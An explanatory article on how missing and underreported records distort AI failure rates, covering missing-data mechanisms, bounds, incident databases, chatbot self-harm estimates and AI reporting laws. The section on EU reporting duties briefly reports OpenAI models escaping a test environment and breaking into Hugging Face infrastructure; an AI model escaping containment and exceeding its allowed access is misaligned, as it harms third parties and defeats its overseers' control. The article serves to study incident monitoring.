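# Non-random missingness in AI incident reports and evaluation data

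## How missing records distort a failure rate

An artificial intelligence (AI) system fails when it harms someone or falls short of its task. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, an automated car might hit a cyclist, or a coding assistant might delete a company's database. Incident reports and evaluation results both provide data on how often such failures happen. Incident reports describe failures in real use. Users, journalists, companies and researchers write them, and public databases and government agencies collect them. Evaluation results come from tests in which a system attempts a fixed list of tasks and a person or a program marks each attempt.

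Incident reports and evaluation data both have gaps. Many failures in real use go unreported, and some test runs crash, time out or end in a refusal and are never scored. These gaps distort a failure rate mainly when the missing records differ from the surviving ones, which they often do because whatever removed a record was related to its content. For example, users seldom report good answers, and news editors seldom run stories about AI systems that worked.

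A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred. In an evaluation, the exposure is known because the evaluator chose the number of tasks, but incident reports don't include it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore list the population of deployments behind the incidents among the data that a study would need to turn counts of harm into rates. Sometimes another record can supply the exposure. For car incidents, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the miles driven by automated cars, as filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody counts uses of deepfakes, so the paper instead estimates how much deepfake software is in circulation from the "stars" that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing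 site GitHub. Stars are a poor measure of use, so a deepfake rate based on them is much less reliable than a crash rate per mile.

Suppose that a chatbot is used 10,000 times in a month and that 100 of those uses harm the user, so the true failure rate is 1%. Users press the chatbot's complaint button after 20% of the harmful uses. They also press it after 1% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they misread an answer or disliked its tone.

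| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Harmless uses | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All uses | 119 | 9,881 | 10,000 |

The company reads all 119 complaints and correctly finds real harm in 20. Dividing those 20 by the 10,000 uses gives a harm rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate of 1%. Dividing them by the 119 complaints gives 17%, about seventeen times the true rate.

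### Missing cases, missing fields, missing denominators

The 80 harmful uses without a complaint are missing cases, because no record of them exists. A recorded case can also have a missing field, if part of the complaint form was left blank. An outsider who sees the 119 complaints but doesn't know how many people used the chatbot lacks the denominator for a failure rate.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has all three gaps. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 public disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools on someone's behalf. They note that the duplicates cannot be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed or the search missed. They mark a field as missing when the source does not establish the fact, and they left fields with few entries, such as the size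 of financial losses, out of the analysis. They also have no count of agents in use.

That last gap affects how to read the registry's headline share. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81, or 24%, involved harm to a real party. Like the 17% above, this is a share of records, so it depends on who submits them. Across the whole catalogue, only 2 of the 199 weaknesses that researchers or vendors responsibly disclosed had caused harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that happened with no attacker involved. If security researchers disclosed twice as many weaknesses next year, the share of harmful records would fall without agents becoming any safer. The share rose from 24% to 31% when Kumar and colleagues removed the records that first came from one website, the largest single source.

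### Three mechanisms

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed when an analyst may ignore the process that removed part of the data. Statisticians now sort such processes into three mechanisms. To define them, let Y be 1 if a use ended in failure and 0 if it did not. Let X be what the analyst knows about every use, whether or not its outcome was recorded, and let R be 1 if a record of the outcome survives.

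Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything about the case:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1).

The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale whose batteries run out as an example of data missing completely at random (MCAR). A dropped connection is the equivalent in AI testing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) puts slow interfaces and exceeded rate limits (caps on how many requests a provider accepts) in the same class. When answers are lost this way, the surviving ones are a random sample of all the answers, so the estimated failure rate is less precise but not biased.

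Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst has observed:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X).

The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many newcomers, since the gaps can be very uneven. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and if someone noted the surface, the weights are MAR. Suppose the chatbot company replaces its button with a survey that asks users whether an answer harmed them. Business customers account for 2,000 of the 10,000 uses, with a harm rate of 3%, and half of them reply. Free users account for the other 8,000, with a harm rate of 0.5%, and one in twenty replies. Within each group, harm doesn't affect who replies. The company receives 1,400 replies, and 32 of them, or 2.3%, report harm. That is more than double the true rate, because 1,000 of the replies come from business customers. The company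 can correct this because it knows which account each use came from. It weights the rate within each group by the group's share of all uses, and 20% of 3% plus 80% of 0.5% gives the true rate of 1%.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has allowed for X. A scale that fails more often under heavy objects produces such data, and so does the complaint button. Qu and colleagues simulated this problem in AI evaluation. They set up a grid of AI models against test questions, picked some questions at random, and deleted every wrong answer to those questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and half the questions are picked, no harder than the rest. The model keeps 300 right and 200 wrong answers on the untouched half and 300 right answers on the other, so it scores 600 out of 800,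 or 75%. The method that Qu and colleagues propose still ranked the simulated models well despite the deleted answers. However, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct rates, since every model's score can be too high while the order stays right.

The mechanism depends partly on what the analyst knows. If the survey company had discarded the account types, harmful uses would have a reply rate of 32% and harmless ones about 14%, with no recorded variable to explain the difference, and the same replies would be MNAR. The mechanism also depends on why the data are missing. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals, where a model declines to answer, among the causes of MCAR gaps, but later use safety mechanisms to motivate their MNAR simulation. Either classification can be right, because a provider's filter may block a question because of a harmless word, or a model may decline just those questions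 it would have handled badly. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' output, logs refusals flagged by the provider separately from answers its software could not parse. Evaluators who store only a blank lose the evidence they need to identify the mechanism.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that the literature uses the term in two senses. Rubin required the condition to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A data set without gaps is therefore always MAR in Rubin's sense, but it can fail to be MAR in the later, stricter sense, which the formulas above use. Rubin's paper also did not use the term "missing completely at random" and instead had a related condition, "observed at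 random".

### The reporting-probability formula

The complaint example is one case of a general relation. Write p for the true failure rate, a for the chance that a failure gets into the data, and b for the chance that a non-failure does. These two chances are the reporting probabilities. Out of N uses, the data will contain on average Npa failures and N(1 − p)b non-failures, so the share of failures among the records, q, is

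q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.01, a = 0.20 and b = 0.01 this gives 0.0020 / 0.0119, the 17% found above. The relation is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of failures for each non-failure:

q / (1 − q) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p).

The true odds of harm are 1 to 99. Harmful uses are twenty times as likely to produce a complaint, so the odds among complaints are 20 to 99.

The share is unbiased when a = b, even if both are low. If users complained about 1% of harmful uses and 1% of harmless ones, the company could expect 100 complaints, one of them about harm, and the share would be right. It is also right if every use fails or none does. Otherwise, the share overstates the failure rate when a is larger than b, as with complaints, and understates it when a is smaller. In the simulated test with deleted wrong answers, each wrong answer had a 50% chance of being kept and every right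 answer was kept, so a true error rate of 40% appeared as 25%.

Reported harm per use, by contrast, has an expected value of pa once false alarms are removed. This equals p if every failure is reported and is otherwise too low. If the false alarms were left in, the company would count 119 complaints in 10,000 uses, or 1.19%. That is close to the true rate only because the number of false alarms happens to nearly equal the number of unreported harms, which would not hold if b were slightly different.

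Collecting more of the same data narrows the confidence interval but leaves the estimate seventeen times too high. With 119 complaints, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 10% to 24%. With a thousand times as many uses and complaints, it runs from about 16.6% to 17.0%.

Missing records also distort comparisons. If the company moves its button to a more visible place and harmful uses now draw complaints 40% of the time, reported harm per use doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. A rival chatbot with half the true harm rate, 0.5%, but with users who report half of all harm, would show 0.25% and look worse than the original's 0.2%. A comparison over time or between products is safe only if the reporting probability is the same on both sides. This condition is hard for an incident database to meet. *A pragmatic classification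 framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts six filters between a harm and a database entry, from detection of the harm to the database's own rules of scope, and the reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing each. An incident with a 70% chance of passing each filter would have about a 12% chance of appearing in the database.

The same idea applies to outcomes with more than two values, but there are more unknowns. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) considers customer ratings from 1 to M. The true share of customers at each rating equals the share of all customers who gave that rating, divided by the chance that a customer with that opinion responds. The company can count the ratings it receives, but it can't count the customers at each level who didn't respond. Earlier research cited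 in the paper found that people with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave a review.

### Why the records cannot reveal their own mechanism

If we know the ratio a/b, we can invert the odds formula to recover p from q. But we can't estimate that ratio from the complaints themselves, as two competing accounts of the same month show.

| | True harm rate | Harmful uses reported | Harmless uses reported | Expected harmful complaints | Expected harmless complaints | Expected uses without complaint |
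|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAR account | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20 | 99 | 9,881 |
| MCAR account | 16.8% | 1.19% | 1.19% | 20 | 99 | 9,881 |

The accounts give harm rates that differ by a factor of nearly seventeen, but they predict identical complaint data, so no statistical test on the complaints can favour one over the other, at any sample size. They differ only in how many of the 9,881 silent uses were harmful, which is 80 on the MNAR account and about 1,660 on the MCAR account. To settle the matter, the company would need information from outside the complaint file. If it read 500 silent conversations drawn at random, it could expect to find about 4 harmful ones on the MNAR account or about 84 on the MCAR account.

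Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved this in general. Their argument starts from any MNAR model that an analyst has fitted to incomplete data. They rewrite the model as a product of three factors: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones and the pattern. The data bear only on the pattern frequencies and the observed values. The distribution of the missing values comes entirely from the model's assumptions, so one can take it out and put in the version that MAR would require. The result is a MAR model with exactly the same fit to everything observed and with different predictions for everything missing. (MCAR is a special case of MAR, which is why the table's second row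 serves as an example.)

Analysts sometimes publish tests of MAR against MNAR. Each test is valid only within a particular family of models, and the observed data cannot establish whether that family is right. The theorem implies that every correction for missing records must rely on either a fact from outside the data or an assumption, and analysts need to state which they used. This includes corrections that assume MAR, because the theorem does not show that MAR is true.

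Molenberghs and colleagues show how much assumptions about missing answers can matter, using a survey whose true result later became known. About four weeks before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no, so the quantity to estimate was the share who would turn out and vote yes. Many answered "don't know". The actual share was 88.5%. Nine models that made different assumptions about the "don't know" answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them fitted the observed answers perfectly, yet their estimates still differed widely. When converted to their missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts, all four gave 89.2%.

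The paper presents the result as evidence that missing at random (MAR) is a sensible assumption for the main analysis. That may be reasonable for an opinion poll, but the result is weak support for assuming MAR with incident reports. People usually file those reports because harm occurred, so an analyst has grounds to reject MAR before looking at any records.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who will assume nothing about the missing records can still say something. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value, however large the sample. Horowitz and Manski (1995) observed that survey nonresponse generally prevents this unless one adds untestable assumptions, and that it leaves bounds on the quantity within reach. The derivation for a yes-or-no outcome, which Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*,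 gives as a corollary of a more general result, takes a few lines. Split the true failure rate into a recorded and an unrecorded part:

p = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

The data supply the failure rate among the recorded cases, P(Y = 1 | R = 1), and the shares of recorded and missing cases. They are silent on the failure rate among the missing cases, P(Y = 1 | R = 0), which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible p, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

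P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) ≤ p ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(R = 0).

The upper and lower bounds differ by P(R = 0), the missing share. Suppose that 10% of scored runs are failures. If 2% of all runs lack a score, the true failure rate lies between 9.8% and 11.8%. If 10% lack one, it lies between 9% and 19%, and if 30% do, between 7% and 37%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that without a further assumption, no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true rate. For ratings from 1 to M, Chen and colleagues show that the width of the range is (M − 1) times the missing share. If a tenth of the ratings on a five-star scale are missing, the range for the average is therefore 0.4 stars wide, before any sampling error.

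In the Slovenian survey, counting every undecided person first as a no and then as a yes gave a range of 69.4% to 90.4%, which contains the true figure of 88.5%. The most common way of handling gaps, dropping everyone who hadn't answered both questions, gave 92.9%. This was above the top of that range because it left out people who said no to one question and "don't know" to the other, who could not have counted as a yes whatever they meant by "don't know".

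The same reasoning works for a missing or doubtful field. Kumar and colleagues had 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted. By their coding, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. They then recoded all the debatable records to make this share as small as possible, which gave 27%, and as large as possible, which gave 42%. That range accounts only for doubt about the labels, so it doesn't cover events that never reached the registry.

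For complaints and incident reports, the bounds are usually too wide to be useful. The chatbot company has outcomes for 1.19% of uses, and its bounds on the true harm rate run from 0.2% to 99%. Srivastava and Sah make the general point that for incident databases, the interval widens with the fraction of incidents that go unreported, and that fraction is unknown.

A modest assumption can narrow such an interval a great deal. If the company assumes only that harmful uses are at least as likely as harmless ones to draw a complaint, then by the odds formula the true rate cannot exceed the harmful share of complaints, and the range becomes 0.2% to 17%. If it also has reason to believe that users report at least one in twenty harmful uses, the upper bound falls to 4% (0.2% divided by 0.05). Each added assumption makes the answer more useful but easier to dispute. Manski calls this trade-off the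 Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. The other main corrections narrow the range further, and each also requires an assumption about the missing records. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to surviving records that were less likely to survive. Selection models describe the outcome and the chance of observing it together. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many events every list missed.

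## Public databases of AI incidents

Most public counts of AI incidents come from news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a crowdsourced project, held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. These totals may grow because AI causes harm more often, because people use it more, or because journalists report a larger share of the harm.

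### How news stories become entries

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, court filings or social media posts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, counts 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most people had submitted a single report while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The database therefore depends on what a small group reads, and the number of new entries could fall if one member left, even if nothing about AI had changed.

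The OECD monitor uses software to identify incidents in the news. A commercial news service supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and a language model classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart may become separate entries. For example, reports of a death, the lawsuit that follows and a later feature article could produce three incidents. The monitor also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, such as trend stories that discuss many cases.

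The AIID has fewer duplicates because its editors group reports by event. In the data that Richards and colleagues analyzed, each incident had between 1 and 58 reports. But editors often can't tell where one event ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families. Editors could count this as one incident or as one for each family. They also can't date it precisely, because nobody knows when the faulty components came into use, and the harm continued as authorities placed children in foster care. A chatbot or translation program poses a similar problem when it repeats one mistake for thousands of users.

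The size of a combined list depends on the rules for merging entries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. The merged list had 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier.

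### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Merging duplicates doesn't recover events that never reached a database. The table shows how the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe might affect reports of a fatal driverless taxi crash and of a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes. The percentages are illustrative guesses, since nobody has measured these rates for AI harms.

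| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal taxi crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 99% | 30% |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI played a part | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 40% |
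| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 98% | 80% |
| All six | | 78% | 0.1% |

Each percentage applies only to harms that have passed the filters above it, so multiplying them is valid even if the filters are related. A crash is about 800 times as likely as an unfair score to enter the database. If unfair scores were 100 times as common as crashes, the database would still contain about eight crashes for each unfair score. Better editing would help only a little, because the database's editors control only the last two filters. With perfect capture and no limits on scope, the reporting probability for unfair scores would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%.

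The probability that an incident is reported thus depends on how sudden, visible and severe the harm was, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favor dramatic, clearly AI-related harm to English-speaking victims who have the means to complain, and to miss slow harm spread over many people, especially where companies have reasons to keep quiet.

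Evidence from related fields suggests that some filters remove most cases. Research cited in the paper estimates that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. The underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the rate for today's deepfake scams may differ. If the rate still held, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complainants.

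Attributing the harm to AI may be the harder step in reporting wrongful arrests that follow a mistaken facial-recognition match, because the person arrested may never learn how the police found them. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests a year in the United States from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches by April 2023, but state and local police, who use the technology most, publish no full count. Because so little data connects the arrests to the searches, Mengesha and colleagues declined to estimate a trend.

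Companies are also more likely to disclose some kinds of harm than others. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' mandatory filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about risks that matter to investors. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. All 1,901 were already in a public database, so the study can't show how often companies disclose incidents that nobody else has found.

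### Chatbots and self-harm

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how little of a private harm a news-based database can record. They asked how many conversations a year involve a US user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm from a chatbot that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compared 2024 with 2025. A conversation can be harmful without leading to physical injury.

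The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and composite narratives left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, a language model found 2 matching incidents for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were composite narratives.

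The composite narratives greatly distorted the count. The language model also estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented, and its total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries caused almost all of that increase. One reported OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Those users should count toward exposure rather than harm, because the entry didn't establish that the chatbot had answered them badly.

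The databases could not supply a realistic total, so Mengesha and colleagues built one from other sources. For January 2024 the calculation runs roughly as follows:

- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18% were in the United States. It received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Dividing by that share gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots.
- OpenAI reported in October 2025, from its own conversation data, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week, or 220,000 in the month.
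- OpenAI's tests suggested that its model at the time gave an undesired response in about 60% of such conversations, or about 130,000 in the month.

The estimated rate of undesired responses fell to 20% in August 2025, when OpenAI released a new model, and to 8% in October, after an update. Adding up the months gives these annual totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
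| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while a relevant conversation became much less likely to go wrong. The totals rest on several assumptions:

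- The 0.15% rate from October 2025 applied in every week of both years, to US users as well as others, and to every company's chatbot.
- Shares of web traffic reflect shares of users, and user numbers grew in a straight line between published figures.
- Each relevant user had one relevant conversation a week. In reality some had several, and a conversation that continued into a new week counts twice.
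- ChatGPT's rate of undesired responses applied to its competitors, to users who had chosen a different model, and to the months before the oldest tested model came out.
- The rate applied to ordinary conversations, although OpenAI had measured it on "challenging" ones.

The last assumption probably makes both totals of harmful conversations too high, since chatbots should do better in easier conversations. The harmful share depends on fewer assumptions. Errors in the number of users or in the 0.15% rate cancel out if they are the same in every month, because those figures are used to calculate both harmful conversations and exposure. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If competing chatbots had about a third of the use in 2025 and stayed at 0.60, the overall share would have fallen only to about 0.42.

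Annual totals also show only that harm rose from 2024 to 2025, hiding the decline in late 2025. On the same inputs, the monthly number of harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to roughly 650,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 by December.

Mengesha and colleagues classify each harm by the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. When exposure rises, the harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" if it falls. When exposure falls, the same two cases are called "concentrating" and "receding". To allow for error, they gave the harm totals an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% range from half to twice the estimate, and the exposure totals a factor of 1.5. They drew thousands of random values from these ranges and classified each draw. About 82% of the draws were mitigating and 14% escalating. A further rule shifts weight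 to "unclassifiable" when the draws differ on the direction of a trend, which gives final weights of 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

These weights depend on the uncertainty factors, which are rough guesses. The method also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is a multiple of the exposure estimate. This overstates the uncertainty from some errors that would cancel, such as a wrong number of users, and may understate the uncertainty about whether OpenAI's test results apply to real conversations on other chatbots.

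### When bias cancels out of a trend

An incomplete database could still show whether harm is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. To test this, write h for the harm per unit of exposure, E for the exposure and r for the reporting probability of a harm. The expected number of recorded harms, C, is

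C = h × E × r.

(If duplicates remain, r is the average number of entries per harm and can exceed 1.) Dividing the count in period 2 by the count in period 1 gives

C₂ / C₁ = (h₂ / h₁) × (E₂ / E₁) × (r₂ / r₁).

If r is the same in both periods, the last factor is 1, even if the database records only one harm in a million. Dividing the growth in counts by the growth in exposure then gives the true change in harm per exposure. The claim is correct if r stayed constant, but the counts can't show whether it did.

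The self-harm estimates show how much this matters. Suppose exposure tripled and harm per exposure fell to 0.56 of its former level.

| Change in reporting probability | Change in recorded harms | Inferred change in harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | × 0.83 | × 0.28 |
| Stays the same | × 1.67 | × 0.56 |
| Doubles | × 3.33 | × 1.11 |

An analyst who assumes stable reporting would greatly overstate the improvement in the first row and see a deterioration in the last. The conclusion reverses if the reporting probability rises by more than 80%. The individual cases in both databases tripled, which would fit an increase of about that size. But most of these cases involved physical harm, which may not rise at the same rate as harmful conversations, and the counts are very small. For an increase from two cases to six, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 0.5 to 30.

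The overall reporting probability can also change when the mix of harms changes, even if the probability for each kind of harm stays constant. At the filter table's rates for crashes and unfair credit scores, the database would record about 79 incidents in a year with 100 fatal crashes and 1,000 unfair scores. If the next year brought 50 crashes and 10,000 unfair scores, it would record about 49. Total harms would have risen ninefold while the count fell by more than a third. Bias is more likely to cancel in a narrow category, where the harms are similar, than in a total for all of AI.

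Reporting delays can make the latest period look safer than the one before, simply because some of its reports haven't arrived yet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham and colleagues, found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report. The software that Mengesha and colleagues built doesn't count a period until three months after it ends.

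### Attention and routine

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes two ways the AIID's reporting probability may change over time. When AI attracts more public attention, journalists and contributors report more incidents. As AI becomes routine, ordinary failures become less newsworthy and fewer people report them. Trout and colleagues suspect that the growing underreporting outweighs the effect of attention by a wide margin, but they did not measure either effect.

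In their figures, AIID incidents that involved generative AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar spent therefore fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. This ratio is h × r in the notation above, so the figures can't be used to separate a change in harm from a change in reporting. A 91% fall in either harm per dollar or the reporting rate would fit the data, and so would many combinations of smaller falls in both.

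Trout and colleagues also built a broader index that added lawsuits and company figures on banned accounts and removed content. It grew 3.8-fold over the two years, while an index of AI use grew 19-fold. They recalculated the ratio of the broader index to the use index with each data series and each pair of series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This makes it unlikely that one odd series produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a decline in reporting that affected several series at once. The company figures are also biased because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it.

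News stories about the AIID may also prompt more reports to it. In early 2026 the AIID published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a story about the post under a headline that described it as a study.

One possible correction is to measure public attention and adjust for it. Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in a statistical model of deepfake incidents. Raw counts surged in 2023, but after they adjusted for searches and for the supply of deepfake software, the increase appeared to begin in March 2022. However, real harm also makes people search, so if a wave of fraud causes both the searches and the incident reports, the adjustment removes part of the real trend.

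### A check against self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month of each series into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Only two of the five abrupt changes in the California series also appeared in the AIID.

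These results show that the AIID could not have revealed month-to-month changes in safety, even for a technology that journalists follow closely. They don't prove that the reporting probability changed, because with so few incidents a month, random variation could hide a real relationship. The two series also covered slightly different sets of cars, since the AIID included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision.

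From December 2020 to November 2024, raw AIID counts were nearly flat, while incidents per million miles driven fell slightly, by 0.023 a month. The researchers conclude that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents. The evidence for a decline is weak, because if there were no trend, a slope at least this steep would still appear by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). Even a real decline could be due to less reporting per crash.

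Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government instead of news reports. They counted 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated driving rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their method gives this harm a 91% weight for "mitigating".

Mileage is the less reliable of the two figures in that calculation. For 2025 the researchers extrapolated total mileage from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the first would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the second would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the crash rate fell whichever estimate is right, provided that the companies reported the same share of crashes in both years.

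### What reporting laws would add

A legal duty to report mainly affects the disclosure and capture filters. In the credit-scoring example, raising the pass rates of both to 100% would increase the reporting probability from 0.1% to 2.4%. The remaining harms would go unreported because nobody noticed them, connected them to AI or kept a record, or because they fell outside the law's definition.

The European Union has the broadest duty to report AI incidents, but most of it does not yet apply in practice. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In July 2026 the EU published amendments that postpone the high-risk rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

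According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it isn't explicitly postponed. But it has little to apply to until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk take effect, and those rules are in the postponed sections. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) likewise lists incident reporting among the high-risk obligations that move to late 2027.

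Under a separate duty in Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

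In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state and sets up a hotline for the public. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the two laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither an unfair credit score nor a typical harmful conversation with a chatbot would qualify.

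Researchers disagree about where AI incident reporting is mandatory. Mengesha and colleagues found no mandatory reporting specific to AI outside the EU, California and New York. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also includes China and South Korea. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content", which overlaps only partly with harm caused by AI.

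Confidentiality would leave another gap, because Article 73 reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and neither US law requires the state to publish the reports it receives. Regulators may therefore learn about many more incidents while the public databases remain just as incomplete. Within the EU, reports go to different authorities, which are not required to combine them. The July amendments reduce this problem somewhat. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and will receive some of the serious incident reports.

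Even regulators may not have a full count of AI incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected.

Penalties can also discourage voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems work well both for punishing companies and for learning from their mistakes. US aviation separates these two functions between agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while NASA, which has no power over them, runs a voluntary reporting system and can guarantee anonymity. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses and smaller failures that fall below the legal thresholds.

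New reporting duties will also interrupt trends in the number of reports. When the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, incidents involving the systems they cover should become much more likely to be reported. European authorities will probably receive more reports even if AI becomes no more dangerous, so they will need to avoid comparing totals from before and after that date.

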